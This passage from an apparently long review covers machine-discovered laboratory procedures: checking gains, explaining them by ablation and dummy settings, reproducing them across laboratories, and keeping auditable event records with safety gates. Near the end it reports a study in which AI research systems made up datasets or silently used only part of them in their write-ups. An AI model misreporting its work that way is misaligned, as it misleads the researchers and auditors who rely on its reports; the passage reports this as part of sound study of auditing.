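so checking three would have exposed the problem about 97 per cent of the time. If only four of 40 are doubtful, even ten checks would miss them all 30 per cent of the time. The experts should start from the raw scans without seeing the software's answer. They should check some declared failures too, since otherwise nobody learns how often the software misses a real success.

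### Automated analysis in 2025 and 2026

The re-analysis published in January 2026 gives a rough measure of how reliable the A-Lab's software is. Using the broader definition of success, members of the team that built the software upheld 90 per cent of the successes it had reported. But this figure applies to the 2023 software and doesn't include targets that the software missed. According to the corrected paper, the software is generally reliable at identifying the main compound in a sample but may not identify mixtures conclusively. Szymanski and colleagues recommend better algorithms for impurities, along with electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

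Disorder was still causing errors in 2025, and not only in automated laboratories. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI model that proposes new materials, predicted a supposedly new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and researchers made a disordered version of it. A later crystallographic analysis found that this version was the same as a tantalum chromium oxide reported in 1972. The older compound was in MatterGen's training data, so searching that data for known oxides of the two metals could have raised doubts about whether the compound was new before anyone made a sample.

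## Finding out why the procedure works

Once a team has confirmed a gain and checked the analysis behind it, it can start looking for the cause. The easiest method reuses data that the search has already collected. Others need hours of new measurements, a simulation of the apparatus, or a different kind of search. The easier methods mostly show which parts of a procedure matter, and finding out what those parts do takes more work.

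### Which settings matter

A team can start by examining the model that the optimizer built during its search. To check whether such a model can be trusted, Wigley and colleagues in the Canberra condensate team used simple evaporation ramps with six real settings and added a dummy setting that controlled nothing. In their plots of the predicted score, the dummy setting had no significant effect, and the end points of two ramps had the largest effects.

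The model can detect a dummy because it fits a separate correlation length, h, to each setting. In the similarity formula given earlier, moving one setting by a distance d multiplies the similarity by

exp(−d² / h²)

If h is ten times the setting's range, the factor between the two ends of the range is 0.99, so the model predicts almost the same score at both. If h is a fifth of the range, the factor is about 10⁻¹¹, so a trial at one end has almost no effect on the model's prediction at the other.

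The team then removed the dummy and repeated the search. The new search converged faster and produced a better condensate, but the comparison rests on one run of each kind, so luck may have contributed. The method was also slow, because the software averaged over 16 plausible sets of correlation lengths. The search with 16 settings had skipped that averaging, so it couldn't reliably show which settings mattered least.

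Other teams could use dummy settings as a routine control. If the model gives a real setting no more influence than a dummy, there is no evidence that the real setting matters. If a dummy seems to matter, the model is probably fitting noise.

Even a reliable sensitivity plot usually describes only the neighbourhood of the best procedure, because it starts there and changes one setting at a time. A setting may look vital just because the search tuned all the others around it. A steep curve also doesn't show what the setting does to the atoms.

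### Removing parts

Ablation means removing or resetting one part of a procedure to see whether the result depends on it. The team makes the change on the real apparatus, so a badly fitted model can't distort the answer.

The magneto-optical trap shows what this costs. Tranter and colleagues could test one sequence about every ten seconds. With ten repeats, resetting each of the 63 settings in turn would take

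63 × 10 × 10 s = 6,300 s

or an hour and three quarters. There are 63 × 62 / 2 = 1,953 pairs of settings, and testing them all would take about 54 hours. The team doesn't report doing either.

Pairs matter because one part of a procedure can cover for another. Suppose two steps both compress the cloud and either is enough. Resetting one changes almost nothing, so both look useless. The interaction between them is

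I = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses from resetting each step alone and Δ₁₂ is the loss from resetting both. If each reset alone costs 1 per cent of the optical depth and the two together cost 30 per cent, I is 28 per cent and the steps are backups for each other. If each alone costs 30 per cent and both together also cost 30, I is −30 per cent, which suggests that the steps work only as a pair.

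A team can save most of the 54 hours by starting with larger pieces. The trap sequence has three waveforms, two for laser frequencies and one for a magnetic field. Testing all eight combinations of the machine's waveforms and their smooth human versions would take about 13 minutes and show whether the jumps matter in all three. Cutting each waveform into seven blocks of three milliseconds gives 21 blocks, and testing all 210 pairs would take just under six hours. The team could then split only the blocks that matter.

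These times are minimums, because the team also has to keep rerunning the original sequence for comparison in case of drift. The team would also have to retest any pair it wanted to build a theory on, because a test with the usual 5 per cent threshold would flag about 98 of the 1,953 pairs even if none of them mattered.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Setting the magnetic field to zero for a millisecond removes part of what holds the atoms, so zero isn't a neutral choice. Using the value from the smooth ramp tests whether the difference from the human procedure matters, while using the average of the steps before and after tests whether the jump matters. A report of an ablation should say which value the team used.

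Researchers can apply the same idea to a neural network. Schlömer and Bohrdt describe a study of networks that sort simulated magnets into ordered and disordered states. The researchers showed the network smaller and smaller patches of the magnet and found that it could classify the states more reliably from the relation between particular pairs of sites, which gives the energy, than from the overall magnetization. Physicists understand energy, so this result is much more useful to them than a list of weights.

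Ablation works less well when every step contributes a little. Small manual changes to the trap's sequences only made them worse, so resetting each of the 63 steps in turn might produce a modest loss every time and no obvious pattern. That result would be evidence against any explanation based on a single key step, but it wouldn't provide a better explanation.

### Watching a controller cool one atom

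A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no fixed sequence to take apart, because it reacts to what it measures. Researchers can instead record what it does in many situations and look for a rule. Peters, Wang and colleagues did this with a neural network that cools a single caesium atom (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling*, 2026).

An optical tweezer holds the atom inside a cavity, a ring of four mirrors that light travels around many times. The atom swings back and forth along the tweezer, and its position changes how much light gets through the cavity to a photon counter. The count is lowest when the atom is at the centre of its swing and rises as the atom approaches either end.

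The network sets the depth of the trap every 27 microseconds. A deep trap slows the atom more as it moves away from the centre, and a shallow trap speeds it up less on the way back. With the right timing, the atom loses energy on every swing. Timing is difficult because the network gets only noisy photon counts, which look the same on both sides of the centre. Its input is four numbers from each of the last seven intervals: the previous action, the latest count, a running average and a trend. The reward is higher when the count is low or falling, and it includes a bonus for keeping the atom in the trap.

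Peters and colleagues first trained a network for about a million steps in simulation, because each experimental run takes at least a second. They then used this network to collect about 6,000 steps of data on the real apparatus. They trained a second network from random weights on those data and its own runs. It reached 90 per cent of its final reward in about 350 runs.

The second network cooled the atom with a time constant of 388 ± 14 microseconds, or about two swings of the atom. The time constant is how long the energy takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. The atom's energy along the tweezer fell from the equivalent of 429 millionths of a degree to 45 millionths. Without feedback, the atom cooled much more slowly. The figures are averages over 148 runs and include only atoms still in the trap at the end.

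The team also compared the networks in simulation with a differentiator, a standard controller that responds to how fast the signal is changing. They had tuned the differentiator to keep about as many atoms as the first network did. The scores below combine each controller's best performance with the range of conditions in which it stayed near that best. Higher is better, and 1 is the maximum.

| Controller | Atom survival | Cooling time | Final energy | Overall |
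|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained in simulation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Network trained on the apparatus | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Differentiator | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

To find out why the network did better, the team ran 40,000 simulated episodes and mapped the damping force against the atom's position and velocity. A simulation gives both exactly, whereas the experiment provides only photon counts. The network applied nearly the same force whenever the atom had the same position and velocity, while the differentiator's force varied more. The network's peak damping force was also about twice as large.

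Peters and colleagues conclude that the network uses its longer history to work out the atom's motion more accurately, and can therefore push harder without destabilizing the atom. Overseers need explanations like this one because a physicist can understand "it pushes twice as hard at the right moment" without reading any weights, and can guess that the advantage will shrink if the photon counts get noisier.

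But the maps describe the network trained in simulation, and the other network achieved the 388 microseconds. Their cooling scores differ enough that they may not use the same strategy. The maps' accuracy also depends on the simulation, which treats the atom as having only two energy levels. The simulation's survival predictions followed the experiment near the usual laser frequency but were less accurate when the team tuned the laser below the atom's resonance.

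The measurements also leave out some of the atom's motion. The photon count depends mainly on movement along the tweezer, so a controller could cool the atom in that direction while heating it sideways. The team therefore used survival as its main experimental check, since an atom that gets too hot escapes the trap. This check would detect severe heating, but an atom can warm up considerably without escaping.

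The claim about the longer history would also benefit from a direct test. If it is right, a network that receives one interval instead of seven should have a blurrier map. If the stronger force causes the faster cooling, capping the force at the differentiator's peak should remove most of the advantage. Both tests would be fairly easy to run in simulation, but the team reports neither.

### Searching for designs that people can read

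A team can also change the search so that it produces results that are easier to understand. Much of this work comes from the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, who use software to design quantum experiments. Their early program, MELVIN, combined standard optical parts into arrangements that Krenn needed days or even weeks to understand, according to Scientific American. Its successor, THESEUS, produced designs that the group could understand almost immediately. The work of understanding MELVIN's designs was still useful, because once the group had understood one of its solutions, Krenn said, they "were immediately able to generalize" it.

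A later program, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle two particles that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. The program's design looked nothing like the method physicists had known since 1993, and Krenn was convinced that the design was wrong. The group then found that the design used ideas from multiphoton interference, another area of optics, and a separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing built the experiment, and it worked.

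In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) went further and searched for general rules. They compare such a rule to a program that makes an N-sided polygon by drawing a side and turning 360/N degrees, N times over. The program works for any number of sides, and a reader can see why. They wanted similar programs that would give the right arrangement of light sources for quantum experiments with four photons, six, eight and so on.

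Finding such a program for a given family of quantum states is hard, but running a program to see which states it produces is easy. The team therefore generated 56 million examples from random programs and trained a language model to work backwards from states to programs. Given the first three states of each of 20 families that interest physicists, the model found programs that kept working beyond those three for six families. Physicists already knew general designs for four of the six, and the other two were new. In the new programs, each pass through a loop adds the same group of light sources, so a physicist can read the construction rule directly. The review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) also describes this readability as the main benefit.

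The same approach can make a complicated machine simpler. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better versions of LIGO, which detects gravitational waves by comparing laser light from two arms four kilometres long. Their software adjusted a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with up to 463 settings. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the software could change the layout by changing only the settings. In simulation, it found more than 50 designs that outperformed LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the team had optimized Voyager for the same signals.

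Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the raw designs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team therefore simplified them. The software set each mirror or beam splitter to its highest or lowest transparency and kept the new setting if the sensitivity barely changed. This typically removed most of the lasers. People then replaced some groups of parts with simpler equivalents, and the software optimized what remained.

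Simplifying a design can greatly reduce its performance. For a detector aimed at the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the team gave up half the sensitivity for a simpler layout. The volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so the simpler detector would observe about an eighth as many events. A laboratory could use the simple version to understand the idea and still build the complicated one, but it would then need to check that both work the same way.

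Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. Their best evidence concerns the one for supernovae, which contains mirrors weighing only 10 grams. They suspected that the pressure of light on these mirrors amplified the signal, so they switched that pressure off in the simulation by making every mirror infinitely heavy. With the pressure on, the signal was about 1,000 times stronger and the noise only slightly higher, so the light pressure supplies the amplification. This ablation removes a physical effect instead of a part, which brings it much closer to an explanation. A laboratory can't make mirrors infinitely heavy, but it could try heavier ones.

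### When many different answers work

If many differently shaped procedures work about equally well, as they did in the magneto-optical trap, the shape of any one of them may have no explanation worth finding. Simulations suggest that this is common in some kinds of problem.

*Reinforcement Learning in Different Phases of Quantum Control* (2017) describes software that steers a simulated quantum bit into a target state within a fixed time. With plenty of time, infinitely many procedures work perfectly, and they have nothing in common. With less time, no procedure is perfect, but many are almost equally good, and finding the best seems as hard as finding the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms in a glass. With very little time, different versions of the search settle on nearly the same procedure.

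The study measures how much the good procedures disagree. For settings that switch between two limits, scaled to +1 and −1, its measure amounts to

q = average over all steps of (1 − m²)

where m is the mean value of the setting at that step across all the good procedures. If they are identical, q is 0. If they are unrelated and there are many of them, q is close to 1.

*Glassy Phase of Optimal Quantum Control* (2018) finds a similar pattern in a system of many interacting particles. Near-perfect procedures become very common, while the best one appears exponentially hard to find. The paper maps the solutions using a technique that reduces many dimensions to two, and they fall into clusters. A laboratory that has run its search many times could draw a similar map. If its solutions form a few clusters, each cluster may have its own mechanism.

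Some searches are less rugged than this. Wigley and colleagues suggested that their condensate problem had no poor local optima, because even Nelder-Mead always reached condensation. They had far fewer settings than the trap team, and reaching condensation is easier than finding the best possible procedure.

I think a team should therefore repeat the search before trying to explain a procedure, and perhaps also shorten the time the procedure is allowed. If independent searches still agree on a feature, physics probably requires it. But some agreement happens by chance. Five unrelated sequences that switch between two limits will all match at a given setting one time in 16, or at about four of 63 settings, and a physicist could easily devise a theory to explain those chance matches.

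### Testing an explanation

People can easily think of a plausible explanation once they know the result. The study by Arlt and colleagues gives a rough measure of this problem. For 12 of the 20 families, the language model wrote a program that reproduced all three states it had been given, but six of those programs got the next state wrong. The six programs followed valid patterns that fitted the data, but not the pattern the team wanted. An explanation based on a few successful runs can fail in the same way.

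A useful explanation has to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried. The team should write down the prediction, including the rough size of the effect, before running the experiment. Almost any change to a well-tuned procedure makes it worse, so even someone with no idea how the trap works could safely predict that a change will reduce the optical depth. Predicting which of two similar changes will do more damage is a better test, because a guesser would be right only half the time and would get five in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time.

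Predicting how the best procedure will change under new conditions is better still. If the trap's sequence works by releasing and catching atoms, as Tranter and colleagues speculated, atoms in a hotter cloud should fly further during each release, so the best release should be shorter. Similarly, if the plateaus in the lithium ramp give the atoms time to share out their energy, the plateaus should get longer when the atoms collide less often, which experimenters can arrange by changing the magnetic field. If a new search under those conditions produced plateaus of the same length, that would be evidence against the explanation.

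When a procedure has two possible explanations, the team needs to test a change for which the explanations predict different results. For example, the designers of the general-purpose gravitational-wave detector have published two accounts of how it works. Krenn and colleagues attribute its low noise at low frequencies to a three-kilometre cavity, which exploits how light pressure in the arms links different kinds of noise. Quanta Magazine reports that the design took months to understand and probably uses principles that Russian physicists worked out decades ago. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's group, gives the second account, which is that the design partly cancels an effect in the arms that narrows the range of frequencies the detector can pick up.

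Both accounts may be partly right. The team could compare the new detector with Voyager again, with light pressure switched off in both simulations. The advantage should mostly disappear if it comes from handling the noise that light pressure causes, and mostly remain if it comes from the arrangement of the cavities alone. Krenn and colleagues show curves without light pressure for their other two designs, but not for this one.

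Building a design is a weaker test of its explanation than it seems. The Nanjing experiment showed that the entanglement design works, but the software's calculation had already predicted that. There is better evidence that people understand MELVIN's solution, because Krenn's group used the idea behind it to create designs that the program had not produced.

AI can now help build and compare explanations. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote physical models for three earlier experiments and fitted them to the data. In one case it rejected models that looked promising but were physically impossible. In another it measured how much each physical effect contributed to the model's success. The agent still made errors in scientific reasoning, and its answers can vary from run to run. Its explanations need the same test as a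 person's. Because it can produce them quickly, the team may need to choose in advance which ones are worth an experiment.

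## Repeating the procedure on other days and other equipment

A team that can't explain its procedure has to find out by experiment where the procedure stops working. The team needs separate tests to show whether it works on the same equipment today, on the same equipment next month, and in another laboratory.

A confirmation run tests a procedure only under the conditions of the day it is run. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) describes a robotic laboratory that searched for a recipe for gold particles about 5 nanometres across, then repeated the one from experiment 41. The original and repeated products gave broadly consistent scattering patterns. The team left tests on other hardware for later.

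A finely tuned procedure can pass such a test and still fail elsewhere, because the search tunes it to the quirks of one apparatus. Suppose a laser's frequency readout is 1 megahertz too high. The search still finds the light that works best but records the wrong frequency for it. Every repeat on that apparatus includes the same error, so nobody notices. A second laboratory that enters the recorded number gets light of a different frequency, and so does the first laboratory if its readout drifts.

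Knowing why a procedure works narrows down what to control when repeating it. A chemist who knows that water spoils a reaction will dry the solvent and ignore the room lights. Without an explanation, water and light could both matter, as could the age of a reagent or the speed of a pump. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) warns that instrument drift, ageing reagents and changes in the surroundings can quickly degrade a control policy that assumes stable conditions.

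### Thirty settings and thirty sensors

One response is to measure the surroundings and let the software adapt to them. *High-dimensional reinforcement learning for optimization and control of ultracold quantum gases* (Milson, Tashchilina and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this at the University of Alberta, on an apparatus that cools rubidium atoms and holds them in a magnetic trap. The number of atoms drifted however carefully people tuned the apparatus. The team gave the software control of 30 settings and access to 30 readings of the surroundings, including room temperature, humidity, laser power and magnetic fields. They took most readings at the end of each cycle with the controls at fixed values, so that the last choice of settings would not affect the readings.

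The team compared two ways of using these readings. In the supervised method, a neural network learned to predict the number of atoms from the settings and the readings. Before each run, a second program searched for the settings predicted to give the most atoms under the current conditions. In the reinforcement-learning method, a network chose settings directly from the readings and learned from the number of atoms that resulted. Each network eventually learned from 10,005 runs, which the team collected over about three months.

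For the main comparison, the team alternated among the reinforcement-learning controller, the best fixed settings people had found, and the best fixed settings from the supervised method. Over 160 rounds, the controller consistently produced more atoms than either set of fixed settings.

The supervised method did badly when it chose new settings for every run. The logarithm of the atom number had a variance of 0.14 over 160 runs, compared with 0.01 for the fixed human settings. Taking the logarithm as base 10, which matches the paper's examples, the atom number typically varied by a factor of 2.4 with the supervised method and 1.3 with the human settings.

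Both methods had the sensor readings, so access to them was not enough to produce steady results. The supervised network predicted well how the atom number would drift when the settings stayed fixed. But choosing the highest prediction favours settings whose results the network overestimates, which is the optimizer's curse again. The team also had time for only a partial search before each run, and the chosen settings varied erratically from one run to the next. The reinforcement-learning network didn't need this search, and it also received its own recent results, which could reveal changes the sensors missed. These differences probably explain its steadiness, though the experiment doesn't separate them.

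At the team's usual pace, 160 rounds of three runs take about six hours. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the controller can cope with a day's drift, but weak evidence that it can cope with drift over the next season.

The supervised network still helped identify which conditions matter. Milson and colleagues shuffled the recorded values of one condition at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling room temperature, humidity, the power of two cooling beams or the polarization of one worsened them most. This gives another laboratory a short list of conditions to match first. It doesn't prove that humidity affects the atoms, because humidity may vary along with something else.

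### Keeping up with drift

Another option is to repeat the search whenever performance falls. *Optimizing loading of cold cesium atoms into a hollow-core fiber* suggests using M-LOOP this way. In that paper, several searches without prior knowledge reached good settings in a reasonable time.

Software that searches continuously must choose which old measurements to trust, which *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls the core question in optimizing a system that changes over time. In *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems*, Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues (2025) kept only the latest 40 measurements. They simulated a set of X-ray optics whose beam must stay within about 1 micrometre of its target. On the real equipment, an operator has to check the alignment about every 10 minutes. In ten simulations with steady drift, more than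 80 per cent of the software's trials stayed within the limit. The real system would also need a way to measure the beam's position without interrupting the experiment.

Sometimes the same recorded settings do not put the equipment back in the same state. Saha, Charoensombutamon and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Experimental Optics with Sample Efficient Machine Learning Methods*, used motors to align a laser with an optical cavity. The motors had some play, so the same command did not always put a mirror in the same place. When an optimizer like the one in the magneto-optical trap experiment returned to its best recorded settings, the score was often lower than before.

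The team then trained a controller to make relative adjustments based on the light coming through the cavity, as a person would. Starting from random misalignments, it reached an efficiency of 0.92 in about 10 steps, which took less than a minute. The best manual alignment reached 0.96. For a procedure like this, instructions for correcting an error are more useful than a list of positions.

The largest test of continuous correction is on Google's Willow quantum processor. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), by Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, describes a controller that adjusts more than a thousand settings while the processor corrects its own errors. When the team deliberately made several settings drift, performance without the controller's adjustments got steadily worse. The controller lowered the average rate of uncorrected errors by 24 per cent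 and made that rate 2.4 times steadier. Adjusting the error-correction software as well raised these gains to 31 per cent and 3.5 times. Under natural drift the benefit was smaller, and the controller reduced the size of slow fluctuations by about 4 decibels, or a factor of 1.6.

The controller's score was the rate at which the processor detected errors. That rate could also fall if detection got worse, so the team measured the uncorrected errors independently. The controller needed about 130 rounds of learning to recover from a sudden jump, and it briefly fell behind when drift was too fast. It also has to keep trying slightly different settings, most of them worse than the current best, to detect when the best settings change. The controller is therefore harder to approve than a fixed procedure, because next month it may use settings that nobody has tested.

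### Testing tolerance

If a procedure has to stay fixed, the team should find out how much error it tolerates. For each setting, they need the calibration error, which is how far the true value may be from the displayed value. They shift the setting by that amount in each direction, run the procedure several times at each shifted value, and plot the loss. For the trap's 63 settings, ten runs in each direction at ten seconds per run would take three and a half hours.

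Near a smooth optimum, the loss is roughly

loss = k · e²

where e is the error in the setting and k measures how sharp the optimum is. If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation s, the average loss is k · s².

Suppose procedure A scores 100 and procedure B scores 97. A loses 8 points for an error of 1 megahertz in the laser's frequency, while B loses half a point. (These numbers are invented.)

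| Error in laser frequency | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 |
| 0.5 MHz | 98 | 96.9 |
| 1 MHz | 92 | 96.5 |
| 2 MHz | 68 | 95 |

If s is 1 megahertz, A averages 92 and B averages 96.5, so B, the second-best procedure, is the better choice. A is better only in a laboratory that can keep s below about 0.63 megahertz. The trap team found many sequences within a few per cent of the best, so choosing the most tolerant of them might have reduced performance very little.

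Small losses also add up. If each of 63 settings causes an average loss of 0.5 per cent and the losses add, the procedure loses about 30 per cent. Settings can also interact, so the team should finish with a few dozen runs in which every setting has a random error. Settings that share a reference, such as several lasers locked to the same signal, should shift together, as they would in practice. The team should also vary other conditions, such as the batch of reagent.

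A controller that reacts to its measurements needs a slightly different test. Reinschmidt and colleagues applied hidden shifts to the laser frequency, ran each shift up to 200 times, and plotted the reward against the size of the shift. The controller trained with shifts needed only one image to correct for a sudden jump partway through a run, even though its training had included no such jumps. Its reward still fell at large shifts because it took longer to find the right frequency. Another laboratory can use the plot to see how large a difference the controller can handle.

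### Chemical procedures as code

A chemical recipe can fail elsewhere because its author left out a detail. "Dissolve in a minimal amount of solvent" is enough for an experienced chemist but not for a robot. A group at the University of Glasgow developed a programming language, XDL, to make such instructions explicit. The group also built the Chemputer, a modular robot organized around four kinds of operation, which Chemistry World lists as reaction, workup, separation and purification.

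An XDL program lists chemical steps, such as adding a certain amount of a reagent to a reactor, without specifying the equipment. Mehr and colleagues (2020) explain that software identifies the hardware the procedure needs, then translates the procedure into commands for a particular robot. The same "add" step might run a pump on one machine and a pipette on another.

Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024), in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, shared XDL programs between Glasgow and Vancouver. These were the yields on the two laboratories' Chemputers:

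| Synthesis | Vancouver | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Carbene precursor, up to the intermediate | 45% | 88% |
| Carbene precursor, final step | 82% | 47% |
| Protected boronic acid, original program | 59% | 59% |
| Protected boronic acid, improved program | 72% | 71% |
| Second building block | 72% | 78% |

The boronic acid is the best example of why sharing code helps. The Glasgow team matched the Vancouver team's yield on the first attempt, then noticed from the detailed program that the drying step wasted material. The Glasgow team fixed that step, and the Vancouver team confirmed the improvement.

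The synthesis of the carbene precursor was harder to reproduce. Glasgow had changed the program to automate the final crystallization, so the laboratories were no longer running identical procedures. The team attributes the differences to crystallization, which is sensitive to gas flow, vacuum pressure and the size of the solid grains. XDL also required fixed solvent volumes, while a chemist would adjust them by eye. The overall yields were still close, at 37 and 41 per cent, so comparing only those figures would have hidden two large disagreements.

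These were mostly familiar, reliable reactions, which makes them an easy test. An unexplained procedure might depend on a detail that XDL deliberately leaves to each robot, such as pump speed. The receiving laboratory should therefore get the original machine commands as well as the XDL program. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that practical deployment still takes a lot of engineering for each kind of chemistry, despite progress in sharing procedures across platforms.

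Most procedures are still ordinary text, often with mistakes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, describe software that turns such text into steps that people and machines can check:

1. A language model looks for errors and proposes the smallest repair it can. The software checks the repair against the original text and tries again if necessary, up to 12 times. It leaves ambiguities it can't resolve for people.
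2. The software maps the operations and their dependencies, then breaks them into 26 standard types of action. For example, adding dye to every occupied well became 17 separate transfers.
3. It assigns each group of actions to one of 45 devices or to a person, writes the device's code, and checks the code against the device's limits.

The best version identified the type of error in 76.8 per cent of 259 faulty protocols from teams in the iGEM synthetic biology competition, compared with 43.6 per cent for the same language model alone. Its repairs scored 55.5 out of 100. In separate tests, it assigned 74.7 per cent of the work to the right device or person, and the code for 63.3 per cent of the automated parts passed the device checks. The code scored 53.8 out of 100 for carrying out the protocol as intended.

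Li and colleagues did not test whether the resulting experiments work in a laboratory. Vague instructions often make it hard to repeat someone else's work, and the software was worst at repairing them, scoring 35.3 out of 100 on protocols the team had deliberately damaged. Repairing discovered procedures carries another risk, because a step that looks like a mistake may be the one that makes the procedure work. GPT-5's handling of fragile cells went against normal practice, and a program looking for errors might have "corrected" it. People should review every repair before the first run.

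### A robot checks the cancer literature

Tests of a single machine-discovered procedure in several laboratories are hard to find. The best-known robotic study of repeatability tested ordinary published findings. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used text-mining software to extract 35,925 statements from 12,260 papers on breast cancer. They chose 74 about drugs that change the activity of a gene and tested them with the robot Eve. Two teams worked months apart in the same laboratory, with slightly different protocols and two types of cancer cell.

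The team found a statistically significant effect for 43 statements, which it called repeatable. For 22 of them, the effect also matched the published one. Six matches were in the same type of cell as the original ("reproducible"), and 16 were in a different type ("robust").

The count of 43 is generous, because a result passed if either team found an effect in either type of cell. With four chances for each result and a 5 per cent threshold, about 14 of the 74 could pass even if no drug did anything. An effect also counted if it went in the opposite direction to the original finding. In one case, resveratrol lowered the activity of a gene in both types of cell, although the original paper reported an increase. The strongest result was that a drug called SAHA lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, which both teams found in both types of cell.

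A failure to match a paper's result doesn't prove the paper wrong, since cells with the same name can differ between laboratories. The study also applied standard protocols instead of copying each original experiment. It shows that robots can test many findings, at an estimated $278 per statement if scaled up. But because both teams used the same laboratory, it doesn't show that an automated procedure will work at another site.

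### Sending the settings or sending the search

A laboratory can share a discovered procedure by sending its settings, or by sending the software and objective so that the recipient can find its own procedure. Only sending the settings tests whether the original procedure works in another laboratory.

The receiving laboratory should first run the new procedure with its settings unchanged, alongside one that both laboratories know well. If both procedures do badly, the equipment is the likely cause. If only the new one does, it probably depends on something specific to the original laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand how closely the results must agree, and recording local changes separately.

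If the procedure works in one laboratory but fails in another, the two can list their differences and match half of the remaining candidates in each test. If only one of 16 differences matters, four tests are enough to find it. Finding several causes that act together would take more tests, and some differences, such as the shape of a vacuum chamber, are too expensive to remove.

Sending other laboratories the search software, rather than the procedure it found, avoids much of this work because the software adapts to each laboratory's equipment. Laboratories already share M-LOOP this way. But each laboratory then has its own unexplained procedure, for which it must set safety limits and confirm the gain. Laboratories using the same software would also share any flaw in its objective, so several could report the same false gain. Their agreement would be convincing only if they also checked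 the gain with an independent measurement.

A compromise is to start a short local search from the original settings. When Thompson's evolved circuit was moved to a new region of the chip, it recovered this way after 100 more generations. Saha and colleagues suggest something similar for their alignment controller, with one pre-trained model serving several set-ups, but they report results from only one set-up. For predictive models, *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) recommends a stricter test that withholds all the data from one laboratory until the end, but its own comparison across laboratories had not yet been done.

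## Keeping a record that an outsider can audit

Outsiders such as another laboratory, a journal or a safety committee usually first see a discovered procedure after the search is over. They did not see the experiments, so they depend on the audit trail, a record that links each result to the steps that produced it. It should show what the software proposed, who or what approved it, what commands the equipment received, what the equipment did, what the instruments measured, and which runs the team left out.

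An outsider cannot answer these questions from a list of final settings. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that set up and supervised a Bayesian optimization of a light-driven reaction over five days. The best settings gave a yield of 59 per cent, but that figure does not show that four of the 22 runs numbered R0042 to R0063 never reached the optimizer. One failed because of an invalid instrument setting, and another was a duplicate with the same setting. The other two produced yields, but the robot's software marked the analysis as failed.

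One of those two was R0060, which yielded 25 per cent. The agent stopped and gave the operator three options: discard the run, accept it by hand, or repeat it. The operator chose to repeat it, and the same settings gave 48.5 per cent, the best result so far.

The first measurement may have been faulty, in which case leaving it out was right. Or the reaction may vary a lot from run to run, in which case 48.5 per cent was partly luck. The final recipe shows neither this uncertainty nor the fact that the operator had seen the disappointing yield before deciding to leave it out. An auditor should therefore check whether the team treated failed analyses with good yields the same way.

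There is some evidence that a fuller record helps auditors find faults. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Both systems sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the ones provided, without saying so in their papers. An AI auditor checking for such faults was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only a system's paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time with the logs and code.

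### One heating step, event by event

Zhang and colleagues, whose safety gate appeared earlier, propose recording each action as a chain of events. The six types of event are proposal, gate decision, dispatch, acknowledgement, completion and compensation. Each event has its own number and a reference to the event that led to it.

Suppose an optimizer wants to heat a flask that must stay below 80 °C. (The example is invented.)

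| Time | Event | Follows | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | 1. Proposal | – | Heat to 90 °C and hold for 600 seconds |
| 14:02:06 | 2. Gate | 1 | Blocked: above the flask's limit of 80 °C |
| 14:02:30 | 3. Proposal | 2 | Heat to 70 °C and hold for 600 seconds |
| 14:02:31 | 4. Gate | 3 | Allowed: flask at 25 °C, reading one second old |
| 14:02:31 | 5. Dispatch | 4 | Command sent to the heater |
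| 14:02:32 | 6. Acknowledgement | 5 | Command in the heater's queue |
| 14:21:40 | 7. Completion | 6 | Flask within 1 °C of 70 °C for 600 seconds |

The final settings would show only "70 °C, 600 seconds", while the chain also shows that the optimizer requested a temperature above the limit and the gate stopped it. Zhang and colleagues' sample description of a heater allows 4 to 150 °C, so 90 °C would be a valid request for the heater itself. The gate blocked it because of a rule about the flask. The record therefore has to include that rule and its version, or nobody can check later whether the gate applied it correctly.

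Acknowledgement and completion are separate events because a heater can accept a command and then fail to heat. If event 7 were missing, the auditor would know that the record doesn't explain something that happened after 14:02:32.

Compensation is a recovery action taken when a step goes wrong. If the stirrer had stopped during the hold, the software could have returned the heater to a safe temperature. The scheme records this as compensation only after checking that the recovery worked. It then labels the failed run by the first event that kept the run from finishing, so that a safety stop isn't recorded as a broken heater.

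If the heater's clock is three seconds slow, its acknowledgement appears to come before the command. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the time on both the device and the computer running the experiment, along with any known offset between them. The "follows" column gives the order of events even when the clocks disagree.

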